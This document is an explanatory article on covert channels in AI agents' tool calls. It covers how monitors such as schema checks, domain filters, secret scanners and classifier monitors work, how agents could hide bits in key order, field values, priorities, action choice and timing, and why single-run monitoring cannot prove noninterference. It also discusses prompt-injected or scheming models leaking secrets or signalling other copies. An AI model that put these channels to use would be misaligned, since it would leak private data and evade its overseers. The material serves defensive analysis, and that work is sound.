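# Covert channels in the tool calls and structured outputs of AI agents

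## Tool calls, monitors and covert channels

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or opening a support ticket. It takes each action by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that ordinary software reads and carries out. A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it, against the system's policy. Tool calls can serve as covert channels. An agent with access to a secret could let the secret affect a harmless-looking detail of a call, such as a ticket's priority, and someone who sees the ticket could work out what it was.

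Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the early 1970s. The problem matters more in practice with AI agents because they handle private data, make many tool calls in a single session, and are supervised largely through checks on those calls.

### The parts of a tool call

Suppose an IT department gives an agent a tool for opening support tickets. A call to it might look like this:

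```json
{
  "name": "create_ticket",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Printer on floor 3 offline",
    "priority": "high",
    "due_date": "2026-12-11",
    "notes": "Second report this week. Restarting did not help."
  }
}
```

The tool name, `create_ticket`, identifies the action, and the arguments are the named values below it. Every tool has a schema, which lists the fields it accepts and the type of value each may hold. This tool's schema might require a title and a priority, restrict the priority to low, medium or high, and make the due date and notes optional. The notes field accepts any text.

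Tool calls in real systems differ more in format than in content. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside software, places the tool's name and arguments inside a numbered request (*Tools*, 2026). OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same two parts, and also "custom" tools, whose entire input is a single free-text field that can hold any string, such as a block of Python code.

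By default, a model on OpenAI's interface chooses whether to make no call, one call or several, so it can vary the number and order of calls as well as the values in them. If a field is optional, the model also chooses whether to fill it in. OpenAI's strict mode, which forces calls to fit the schema, requires every field to be present, but a developer can still make a field effectively optional by allowing the value "null".

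The formatting of the call can also vary. The example is in JSON, a text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) gives the fields of an object no official order and treats spaces and line breaks between elements as meaningless. It also lets a writer replace any character in a string with a numeric code. The ticket above can therefore be written in many ways without changing its meaning. Parsing libraries vary in whether they reveal the order of fields, so a program that parses the call may discard some or all of these differences, while a log of the raw text keeps them.

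Other programs and people can read a tool call besides the program that executes it. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software sends the call to a server, which may belong to another company. The software should also show the inputs to the user and keep a log for audits. A server can ask for copies of certain arguments in the headers of the web request, where proxies and load balancers can read them without opening the body, so the specification advises developers against doing this with passwords or personal data. Other staff, contractors and agents may then read the finished ticket in its queue. Agents also write to each other directly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a main agent can delegate work to a subagent, which receives its instructions where a user's message would normally go.

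### What monitors check

A monitor is any person, rule or model that inspects an agent's outputs and can flag or block them. The most basic monitor compares a call with its schema. Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, so a server that does this will reject a ticket whose priority is "purple" but accept one marked high, medium or low. The check cannot show whether the printer deserves a high priority or why the agent chose that value.

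Other monitors check where data is going. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated environments, offers a proxy that compares the host in each web request with a list of rules. Docker's *Network policies* warns that the filter does not inspect the content of the traffic, and that allowing a broad domain like github.com also allows all the user-generated content on it, which an agent could use to carry data out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar list of permitted domains and an option to limit an agent to the request types normally used for fetching pages. This makes it harder to send data out but does not prevent it, because the agent can still put data in the address it fetches. University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that an agent with access to a permitted service can still misuse that access. This applies to the ticket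 system, which has to be permitted for the agent to do its job.

Secret scanners search the content itself. GitHub (2025) announced that its server for agents scans the inputs of every tool call involving public repositories and blocks a call by default if it finds an exposed credential. The scanner looks for known patterns. When GitHub (2022) first launched this kind of blocking for ordinary code, it covered 69 patterns, chosen because they rarely cause false alarms. GitHub had also changed the format of its own access tokens to make them easier to recognise. Such a scanner is good at stopping an agent from pasting a token into a public comment, but a customer's diagnosis or the date of a merger has no fixed pattern to match, and a token loses its pattern once someone rewrites it in another form.

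The most flexible monitor is another model that judges whether a call suits the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether to let each risky action proceed. It starts with a quick yes-or-no pass, and only the calls flagged there go on to a slower pass with written reasoning. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something, and withholds the results of earlier tool calls because they might contain an attacker's text. Without those results, if an agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the name came from a database or was made up. This is a serious gap for covert channels, because detecting one often depends on knowing where a value came from. Some actions, including file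 reads and edits inside the project folder, skip the classifier altogether.

The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved calls by hand and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the routine prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier's miss rate on another set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after some hardening and two weeks of adversarial testing with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

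These are useful numbers for conspicuous harm, and I would not stretch them further.

Every test contained a harmful action for the monitor to recognise, even where the attackers had disguised it. A high-priority ticket about a broken printer could be legitimate and still carry a covert signal, with no harmful action to recognise.

Monitors do somewhat better with more context. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI uses a monitor that reads its own coding agents' internal reasoning as well as their tool use, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. The monitor runs after a session ends, so any message in the calls has already been sent.

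*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a message that carries stolen data past both destination filters and content scanners. The message goes to an allowed address, contains no recognisable secret, and looks ordinary to a human reader.

### The confinement problem and the prisoners' problem

This gap is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer has the wrong outputs as evidence if the service does its job badly, but will generally see no sign of it if the service leaks the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to stop such a program from passing information to anyone except its caller.

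Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It could write the data to a file that the service's owner can open. It could lock and unlock a shared file in a pattern that another program reads one bit at a time. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, causing slowdowns that another program on the machine can detect. This last signal is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

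Of Lampson's examples, the bill is the closest to a tool call. The owner has to receive a bill for the service's work, and the service can encode data in the amounts. Lampson thought that a sufficiently restricted form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much stronger measures. Like a bill, a tool call has a proper purpose, but an outside party must receive it and the program under suspicion fills it in.

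Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, is a sufficient remedy. Lampson considered it quite impractical, and it would defeat the purpose of an agent. His alternative was "masking", in which the customer determines what goes on the bill and the service may refuse the job. For channels such as system load, where full enforcement could take a lot of resources, he noted that a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could accept a limit on capacity, the most information a channel can carry reliably.

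In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published a related puzzle with an observer who reads everything. Two prisoners can exchange messages only through the warden's agents, and the warden permits only messages that he can read in full. He hopes to trick one of the prisoners with a forged message. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they accept his terms, provided they can authenticate each message. They then look for a way to hide a second message inside the one he reads. Simmons called this hidden path a subliminal channel.

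Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows in general that if a message carries *r* bits of authentication, the prisoners can use *l* of them (with *l* smaller than *r*) for hidden text, keep *r* − *l* bits of protection against forgery, and leave the open message unchanged. With 20 bits of authentication, a random forgery succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use five of those bits for hidden text, a forgery succeeds about once in 33,000 attempts. Simmons also found that, under reasonable conditions, detecting that the channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

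An agent's monitor can face two problems at once. One is that of the customer in Lampson's confinement problem, who worries about what an untrusted program can leak. The other is the narrower problem of Simmons's warden, who reads every message and can still miss information hidden in it.

### Leaks, covert channels, side channels and steganography

People often use these terms loosely. Suppose the ticket-writing agent can also read the company's email, and has read there that the company is about to be sold.

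If the agent writes "the board has approved the sale" in the notes field and nobody checks the notes, that is an open leak. The message isn't encoded, so anyone who reads the field will see it. Better logging and a competent reviewer would catch it.

If the agent instead marks printer faults as high priority when the sale is going ahead and as medium when it is not, it has used a covert channel. Lampson reserved "covert" for things not intended to carry information at all, such as the load on the machine, and called the bill a "legitimate" channel. Metere also applies "covert" to data hidden in the content of an ordinary message. This broader sense is needed for agents because most fields in a tool call have a legitimate use.

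A side channel is usually defined as unintended leakage through something like timing or size. For example, an outsider who cannot read the company's encrypted traffic might still notice that the agent's calls grow longer whenever a deal is under way. Metere instead counts any signal in the timing, size, number or order of messages as a side channel, including one that an attacker sends on purpose. By the usual definition, an agent that deliberately delays a call to signal "yes" is using a covert channel.

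Steganography means hiding a message so that an observer does not notice it. For example, the agent might word the notes so that an innocent sentence about the printer also encodes the news of the sale. Steganography overlaps with covert channels, but it concerns concealment, while a covert channel concerns a breach of policy. A company that hides a tracing mark in its own documents practises steganography without breaking any rule of its own. A block of scrambled characters in the notes can breach policy without being steganography, because it hides what the message is about but makes it fairly obvious that there is a message.

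### Where a channel comes from and what it needs

In the older literature the sender is usually a planted program. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes it as a Trojan horse, untrusted software that a malicious user has written or otherwise brought into the system. An attacker who targets an agent may not need to install anything. The attacker can try to make the agent itself the sender through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or document that the agent reads. Metere's threat model assumes that the attacker has already succeeded in this, controls what the agent tries to send and when, knows what defences are in place, and cannot alter the monitor.

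The other possible origin is the model. A scheming model, one that pursues its own aims and hides this from its overseers, might use its calls to leave information for another copy of itself or for a later session. Anthropic includes a misaligned model alongside prompt injection in the threat model for its classifier, but says it does not currently see such behaviour in practice. The origin matters to a defender because it changes the likely receiver. An attacker needs the data to reach somewhere outside the company that the attacker can observe, but a model could be writing to another agent inside the company, where filters on outgoing traffic would not catch the message.

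Whatever its origin, a channel needs a secret, which is information that the policy forbids the receiver to learn. It also needs a sender with a choice. If a user asks for the weather in Paris, the location argument leaves little room for a message, because any other city would be a visible mistake. The ticket's priority leaves more room, because a printer fault might reasonably rate medium or high. This is a semantic choice, one between different actions that would all serve the task acceptably. Even a tool that accepts no arguments leaves the agent a choice, because, as Metere points out, an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending.

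The receiver must be able to see the result of that choice. Someone who sees only the finished ticket can't read a pattern of spaces in the JSON, but someone with access to the raw logs may be able to. The sender and receiver also need a shared rule for interpreting the signal, such as "high" meaning that the sale is on. An attacker can include the rule in the planted instructions. A model writing to another copy of itself has no such instructions, so the two copies would have to arrive at the same rule some other way.

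## How many bits a tool call can carry

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A free choice among eight options can carry three bits, because three two-way choices can single out any one of the eight. In general, a choice among *N* options can carry log₂ *N* bits. When an agent makes several independent choices in the same call, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add. A defender can therefore calculate an upper limit on what a call can carry by listing the choices it leaves open and counting the acceptable options for each.

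The real figure is usually lower, because an agent may rarely take some of the options and the receiver may not see every choice.

### Four layers of choice

The choices fall into four layers, according to what changes when the agent chooses differently.

| Layer | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | How the software writes the call, with the same meaning | Order of keys, spaces between elements, invisible characters, `5` or `5.0` |
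| Values | How the agent fills in a field, with little or no effect on the action | "floor 3" or "third floor", an optional field filled in or left empty, extra decimal places, wording |
| Semantic choice | What the agent does | Medium or high priority, a ticket or an email, one plan or another |
| Order and timing | When calls happen and in what sequence | Which of two tickets comes first, the pause between them |

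Metere lists sixteen places where data can hide in an agent's outgoing messages, and most of those in text belong to the representation layer. Some characters take up no space on the screen, and others look identical to ordinary letters, as the Cyrillic "o" does to the Latin one, so a person reading the ticket sees nothing unusual. JSON permits any number of spaces between elements, so only a limit on the length of the call bounds how much data this layer can carry. A defender gains little by measuring that capacity exactly, since software can rewrite the call in a standard form without changing what it does.

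Values are harder to standardize. Suppose a mapping tool accepts coordinates to seven decimal places when three would do. The four spare digits in each coordinate have 10,000 possible settings, so they can carry about 13 bits while barely moving the pin on the map. Rounding would remove those bits. Wording is harder to fix this way because no standard phrasing suits every message.

Metere's list has no separate row for semantic choice, such as opening a ticket instead of sending an email. The nearest entry is the choice between synonyms, or between active and passive sentences, which changes the wording of a message but not the action. A monitor that checks only the form of calls has nothing to correct when an agent chooses one action over another.

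A series of calls can carry bits in its order and timing. If *N* items can go in any order, their order can carry log₂(*N*!) bits, where *N*! is the number of possible arrangements. Metere applies this formula to a batch of images, and it also holds for tool calls. Four searches that an agent could run in any order have 24 possible arrangements, so their order can carry about 4.6 bits. The number of bits that timing can carry depends on how finely the receiver can distinguish the lengths of pauses. Message sizes, which Metere groups with timing, can also carry bits.

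A sender could also hide data in attachments, for example by varying the overall brightness of the charts an agent sends out. Metere calculates that if software forces every image into one of eight brightness levels, each image can carry at most three bits this way.

### Auditing one call

Suppose the IT department adds a category and a location to its ticket tool, so that every call has six fields: title, category, location, priority, due date and notes. The agent must supply all six but may set the notes to "null". To simplify the calculation, assume that this fault allows only one title and one category, and that the notes, if not null, contain one stock sentence.

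| Choice | Layer | Acceptable options | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the six keys | Representation | 720 | 9.5 |
| Location: "floor 3", "Floor 3", "3rd floor" or "third floor" | Values | 4 | 2 |
| Notes: the stock sentence or null | Values | 2 | 1 |
| Due date: any of the next four working days | Semantic choice | 4 | 2 |
| Priority: medium or high | Semantic choice | 2 | 1 |
| Whole call | | 46,080 | 15.5 |

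Six keys can be arranged in 6! = 720 orders, so their order can carry log₂ 720, or about 9.5, bits. The whole call can carry enough information to identify one customer from a list of 46,000, which takes about 15.5 bits.

The table counts only the options that would pass as acceptable, which are far fewer than the schema allows. A date field might accept any day in the next ten years, enough for almost 12 bits, but a printer repair due in 2034 would stand out.

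Only a receiver with the raw text of the call can read all 15.5 bits. Someone who sees just the finished ticket can't see the order of the keys, which leaves 64 combinations, or 6 bits.

Suppose the defender standardizes the call's form. The software writes the keys in one order and spells each location one way, and the tool rejects tickets without notes. That removes 12.5 of the 15.5 bits. The remaining three bits, the call's residual capacity, come from the due date and the priority, which everyone who can open the ticket can see. To remove those bits as well, the defender would have to decide how urgent the fault is, which is the judgement the company wanted the agent to make.

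Metere found a similar difference between channels in tests of a working monitor. When the monitor made only harmless changes to form, key order carried no hidden data, but synonyms and blocks of encoded text still carried everything the sender had hidden in them.

The notes could carry more data than any other part of the example if the agent wrote them itself instead of using a stock sentence. Each word that it could swap for one equally natural synonym adds a bit, so ten such words can carry more bits than the order of the keys. Text that doesn't need to look natural can carry far more per character. Base64, a common way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, carries up to six bits per character, so 22 characters are enough for a 128-bit encryption key.

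An unchecked text field can make the rest of the audit almost irrelevant. Examining the order of keys, for example, achieves little if a notes field is left open. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) made a similar argument about operating systems that let users control access to files. A malicious program on such a system can give away a user's data through ordinary requests, so there is little point in asking how it might do so covertly.

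### Why rare options carry less

The audit gives every option equal weight, but in practice an agent chooses some options more often than others. It might normally mark 95% of printer faults as medium priority and 5% as high. A sender that used the two priorities equally often could send one bit per ticket, but half of all printer faults would suddenly be high priority, and somebody would probably ask why. A sender that wants to keep the usual mix can choose "high" only about once in twenty tickets, so most tickets carry very little information.

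Entropy measures how much. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe it as the average surprise of an outcome, where an outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p*:

H(X) = −Σ P(xᵢ) log₂ P(xᵢ)

A "high" that turns up 5% of the time has a surprise of 4.3 bits, and a "medium" that turns up 95% of the time has one of 0.07. Weighted by how often each occurs, they average 0.29 bits per ticket, less than a third of the one bit given by counting the options. If the agent picks the next working day 70% of the time and each of the other three days 10% of the time, the entropy of the due date is 1.36 bits instead of 2. Together, the two fields carry about 1.6 bits, down from the three left after the audit.

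This lower limit binds only a sender that keeps to its usual habits. Capacity in the strict sense is the most that any choice of frequencies can deliver. Moskowitz and Kang write the information that gets through as

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where X is what the sender puts in, Y is what the receiver sees, and H(X|Y) is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about X. The capacity is the maximum of this quantity over all the frequencies the sender could use. When the receiver sees every choice perfectly, H(X|Y) is zero and the maximum is log₂ *N*, the figure in the audit. A defender should therefore use the count of options for a reckless sender and the entropy for a careful one.

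Noise lowers both figures. Suppose help-desk staff switch the priority to the other value on a random 10% of tickets before the receiver sees them. Even a sender that uses both values equally often can then get at most 0.53 bits per ticket through, instead of one. Metere uses I(X;Y) to measure how much information still gets through a defence, comparing the bits sent with the bits a decoder recovered. Estimating this from the receiver's accuracy can mislead, because accuracy on a finite sample varies around 50% even when the channel carries nothing, and converting any deviation from 50% into bits gives a small positive number.

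### When several actions are equally acceptable

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) considers colluding agents that may communicate only in approved forms. Such agents can still pass information through their choice of action. If policy accepts *M* different actions at some point, and the agents can use each one as an equally likely signal and decode it reliably, the choice carries about log₂ *M* bits. A choice between two actions carries one bit, a choice among eight carries three, and a choice among a thousand carries about ten.

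The result follows because *M* equally likely signals have an entropy of log₂ *M* bits, and reliable decoding loses none of it. This doesn't depend on the form of the call, so tightening the schema doesn't reduce the number of bits unless it reduces the number of acceptable actions. Tailor divides the bits an unprotected agent can send in one turn into those from interchangeable tool names, the order of fields, and the choice between plans. Fixing the form of the call largely removes the first two.

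According to Tailor, an agent with short, predictable outputs is safe when its task has a single valid next step, but real deployments rarely limit the agent to one valid step at every turn.

Tailor's experiments suggest that tasks with more acceptable plans leak more, though tool use fits this pattern less well. Tailor ran small open models on six families of tasks, trained decoders to guess a hidden state from the messages, and measured the decoder's accuracy above the best blind guess. This score was 0.35 for both planning and negotiation and 0.02 for summarisation. Tailor names tool use alongside planning as a weak area, but tool use scored 0.13, fourth of the six.

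The rule is difficult to apply to a real agent because nobody can list every acceptable plan for an open-ended task. A practical substitute is to ask the agent, at each step, how likely it is to take each available action. Researchers who watermark agents have done this at scale.

### Measurements from agent watermarks

An agent watermark is a pattern in an agent's choices that lets its owner prove later that the agent produced a given record of actions. It works like a covert channel through semantic choice, except that it breaks no policy. Its designers want to know how many bits it carries and whether the agent still does its job.

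*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an early design, separates an agent's decision about what to do, such as bookmarking a post, from the details, such as which tags to add. In each round, the software uses a secret key to select some of the possible decisions and makes them somewhat more likely. After enough rounds, the owner can test whether the agent chose the favoured decisions more often than chance would explain.

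But the bias pushes the agent towards options it considered less suitable. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. The agent lists a probability for every available action, and software then picks one using the bits of an identifier instead of a random number. The bits are scrambled with a secret key so that they look random to anyone without it. Each action still comes up with its listed probability.

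This is why the hidden bits don't make the agent worse at its task. Its chance of success depends on how likely it is to follow each possible path through the task. If the marked agent picks every action with the same probability as the unmarked one, whatever has happened so far, then each complete path is exactly as likely as before, and so is success. The hidden bits determine which path the agent takes in a given run.

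When an agent's choices are biased, a slightly worse choice early on leads to a situation that the agent would normally have avoided, where the bias acts again. In *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate that, for a weak bias, the distortion at each step grows with the square of the bias, so halving the bias cuts the distortion to a quarter. But the owner then needs about four times as many steps to detect the watermark with the same confidence, so the total distortion is about the same.

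Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches using DeepSeek-Chat on ALFWorld and ToolBench. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household chores, and the test included one set of familiar tasks and one of unfamiliar tasks. In ToolBench, the agent answers requests by calling real web services, with a limit of ten steps per task.

| Test | Success, unmarked | Success, AgentMark | Success, biased | AgentMark bits per step | AgentMark bits per task |
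|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 1.19 | 25.5 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 0.49 | 4.93 |

AgentMark did not visibly affect success in any of the three tests, so a defender cannot count on detecting such a channel through a drop in performance.

The drop in success caused by biasing is less certain than the first row suggests. When the same results are split into six types of chore, the unweighted average success rate is 91.0% without a mark and 87.8% with the bias, a gap of about 3 points instead of 10.7. No single weighting of the six types produces both of the published averages, so the two conditions may have covered different mixes of chores. Most of the drop was in the longest type, which involves finding and placing two objects. Success there fell from 78.5% to 60.6%, as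 one would expect if small distortions build up over many steps.

ToolBench steps carried fewer bits because the agent often had only one sensible tool to call. At the steps that carried anything, the average entropy was 1.4 to 2.0 bits, depending on the type of task, and AgentMark used 0.8 to 1.5 of them. The average number of bits carried was below the average entropy in all 36 combinations of task type and model. Steps with high entropy did not always carry many bits. In one ALFWorld category, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an entropy of 3.4 bits but carried only 0.8.

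The model also made a large difference. On ToolBench, Gemini carried 0.78 bits per step, more than DeepSeek, but it usually finished in under three steps and so carried only 2.1 bits per task. On ALFWorld, Gemini carried 63 to 81 bits per task, more than twice as many as DeepSeek.

At its ToolBench rate, DeepSeek would need about 26 tasks to carry a 128-bit key, and Gemini would need 61. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek would need about five tasks and Gemini two. With a 128-bit identifier, Huang and colleagues needed about eight surplus bits before fewer than 1% of false records passed verification. Those extra bits would raise DeepSeek's ToolBench total from 26 tasks to 28, which an agent that handles a hundred requests a day would complete in less than a third of the day.

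### How far the watermark figures transfer

AgentMark's reader has the secret key, a log of the agent's choices, and enough of the context to reproduce the probabilities behind each choice. An attacker outside the company would usually have less information. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% showed outsiders only the final actions. A receiver inside the company with access to the logs would be closer to AgentMark's reader.

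The figures are too low in another respect, because AgentMark does not change the arguments of each call or their wording and timing. The ticket audit found three bits in the due date and priority of a single call after fixing the call's form. AgentMark's figures would have included none of those bits, because the agent called the same tool every time.

The listed probabilities are a weak point. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, obtained them in two ways, by asking the agent and by reading the model's scores for each option. The entropies from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.13 across steps. Asking can also change the agent's behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a standard agent that did not list probabilities succeeded on 83.1% of the familiar ALFWorld tasks, against 89.5% for the one that did. The measured capacity therefore depends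 on both the agent and how it is questioned, and the agent's choices in ordinary use may carry more or fewer bits.

Ji and colleagues measured five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ToolBench. The entropy of the models' tool choices was 1.32 to 1.99 bits per step, of which 1.01 to 1.51 bits were usable. The usable entropy is two to three times AgentMark's figure of 0.49 bits with DeepSeek on the same benchmark, so a defender should expect other agents to exceed that figure.

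Rewording can destroy much of a message like this. Huang and colleagues simulated decoding from a reconstructed log by rewording the agent's descriptions of its situation without changing the facts. The agent made the same choice as before in about half of the steps, and the reader recovered the right bits in only 16.8% of steps. According to Ji and colleagues, this test understates the problem because it kept the secret key for each step unchanged. In AgentMark's design, that key depends on the wording of the context, so a reader with only a reconstructed log would also have the wrong keys.

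Renaming the tools does even more damage. Ji and colleagues put AgentMark's identifiers into sets of 20 tasks and tried to read them back. They recovered a 64-bit identifier from 77% of the sets; the rest did not have room for 64 bits. After they renamed the tools, they recovered it from none. For a 16-bit identifier, renaming lowered the success rate from 97% to 63%. When they could match the new names to the old ones, the rates rose to 50% for 64 bits and 90% for 16.

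Their own scheme resists renaming by grouping similar tools and encoding bits only in the choice of group. A renamed tool usually stays in the same group. This roughly halves the capacity, because the choice between tools within a group no longer carries any bits. Errors reduce it further. At 0.632 usable bits per step, a 128-bit identifier would take 203 steps if every bit arrived intact. Ji and colleagues calculate that it would take at least 422 steps with 11.7% of the bits wrong.

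An and colleagues' system, SeqWM, handles missing steps by tying the mark to short sequences of recent actions, so a deleted step spoils only the few sequences that contain it. In a scheme that numbers the steps, one deletion can disrupt everything that follows. SeqWM gains this resilience by giving up the message, so a reader can tell only whether the mark is present.

These losses come from schemes that try to send many bits without changing the agent's usual behavior, which requires the sender and receiver to stay closely synchronized. A simpler signal is harder to destroy. If a ticket's "high" priority means that the company sale is going ahead, the message survives any rewording that keeps the priority.

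### Rate limits and short secrets

Security standards have long limited the rate of covert channels that nobody can fully close. The best-known limits come from the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. According to Gligor, the department published it in 1983 and made it a standard in 1985, and it required the makers of systems in its higher security classes to analyse them for covert channels.

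*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, treats anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. Under the guideline, channels below one bit per second are acceptable in most settings, and a system should, where possible, be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

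The guideline allows slow channels because closing them can make a system worse for its other users. Moskowitz and Kang give an example in which 15 users must all approve a change to a database, and one of them secretly signals by rejecting it. Random rejections by the other users would obscure the signal. But if every user rejected 10% of changes at random, an ordinary change would need about five attempts to go through.

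If each step takes five seconds, AgentMark's 0.49 bits per step on ToolBench come to about 0.1 bits per second. That is a tenth of the acceptable rate and roughly the guideline's threshold for auditing. At that speed, an agent's tool choices could still leak a 128-bit key in 22 minutes. At the full acceptable rate of one bit per second, it would take just over two minutes.

Moskowitz and Kang thought it was a mistake to judge a channel by its rate alone. Capacity is the rate a channel can sustain over unlimited time, but a short secret can leak in a limited time. They imagined a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero as *n* grows, and the capacity is zero. The channel still delivers four bits without error in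 the first 15 units. A channel that sends 100 bits at the start and then only noise also has zero capacity.

They also objected to the guideline's use of "bandwidth" for the rate. In communication theory, bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal occupies, and capacity also depends on the strength of the signal and the noise.

The "small message criterion", proposed as a supplement to capacity, states how long a message a system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* draws a related distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information leaks and systems that fail only if information keeps leaking fast enough.

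An agent may hold both large and small secrets, and a limit on the channel's rate protects the large ones better. A slow channel might need years to leak a whole database of customer records. At one bit per hour, a 128-bit encryption key would take more than five days to leak, but the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company is about to be sold, could leak within the first hour.

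## Why inspecting calls one at a time is not enough

Counting the options in a tool call gives the maximum amount of information it could leak, but does not show whether it leaked any. That depends on whether the agent would have written the same call if the secret had been different, which nobody can tell from the call alone.

### The same call in two systems

Suppose two companies use agents to report printer faults, and each agent can also read its company's email. Agent A marks a fault as high priority if it is the second report that week. Agent B marks a fault as high priority if the emails show that a sale of the company is going ahead, and medium if they do not. In both offices, a printer fails for the second time in a week.

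| | Sale going ahead | No sale |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | high | high |
| Agent B | high | medium |

If both sales are going ahead, both agents write `"priority": "high"`, and the two calls can be identical. Only Agent B's ticket reveals information about the sale, which anyone who knows the rule can read. A monitor that sees only the call cannot distinguish the two, so if it blocks B's leak, it also blocks A's legitimate ticket.

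Agent A has a property that B lacks, called noninterference: what an outsider sees does not change when the secret changes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for systems with several users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group can see. To test this, take any history of commands *w*, delete the first group's commands to get *w′*, and compare what each member *u* of the second group sees:

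output(w, u) = output(w′, u)

The equation has to hold for every possible history. To test this on the printer agents, a defender would change the emails instead of deleting commands, then look at the ticket. This requires both columns of the table, but a monitor watching a live agent has only one.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call the record of one run a trace, and a rule that each run either obeys or breaks a trace property. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property, so a monitor can check it run by run. They call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in other runs. A more familiar example is a requirement that response times average less than a second over all runs, since the response time of one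 run doesn't show whether the requirement is met.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) points out that no finite set of observations can determine whether some hyperproperties hold, so even a monitor that remembers every run cannot check them. For example, a policy might require that every run involving a secret look the same from outside as some run without it. If the monitor has not seen the matching run, it cannot determine whether that run is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

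Approving a list of permitted outputs in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A later version that always outputs the secret bit uses only outputs that the original could have produced, yet it leaks the bit every time. In the same way, a company may accept both "medium" and "high" for printer faults without accepting an agent that chooses between them to reveal a secret.

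### How strong the impossibility result is

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. In its example, a scheduling assistant may tell other people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot holds a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself because the slot offered is free, and only a comparison of the two runs shows that the offer changed with the reason the user was busy.

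A monitor that looks at single runs and never raises a false alarm provably cannot detect that a system's output varies with a secret. A system with only one possible run cannot vary its output, so it is compliant. Any run could have come from such a system, so a monitor that must never flag a compliant run can't flag anything, however capable it is.

This result depends on a very strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose Agent B's written reasoning contained the sentence "the sale is on, so I will mark this as high". Most reviewers would want an alert. Under the proof's definition, that alert would be a false alarm, because another agent might write the same sentence every time, whether or not there was a sale. The result rules out proof from a single run, but a single run can still give good grounds for suspicion.

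Judges miss the leak when the run contains no such clue. Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models ten variants of the scheduling example, three times each, and asked them to approve or block one action at a time. Eight models never blocked a leaking run. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked 3 of 30 leaking runs and 1 of 30 harmless ones. All nine blocked every run in which the agent openly forwarded data to an outsider. When the same models saw the leaking and harmless runs side by side, eight caught the leak all 30 times and Llama-4-Maverick caught it 17 times. The ten variants are very similar, so these scores are a poor guide to how judges would do on messier work.

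A monitor that follows a whole run can still catch things that a check on each call misses. In 22 of 60 runs in another of their tests, an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-30B shared more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose barely helped, leaving 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The running total works because the excess builds up within one run, unlike Agent B's dependence on the sale.

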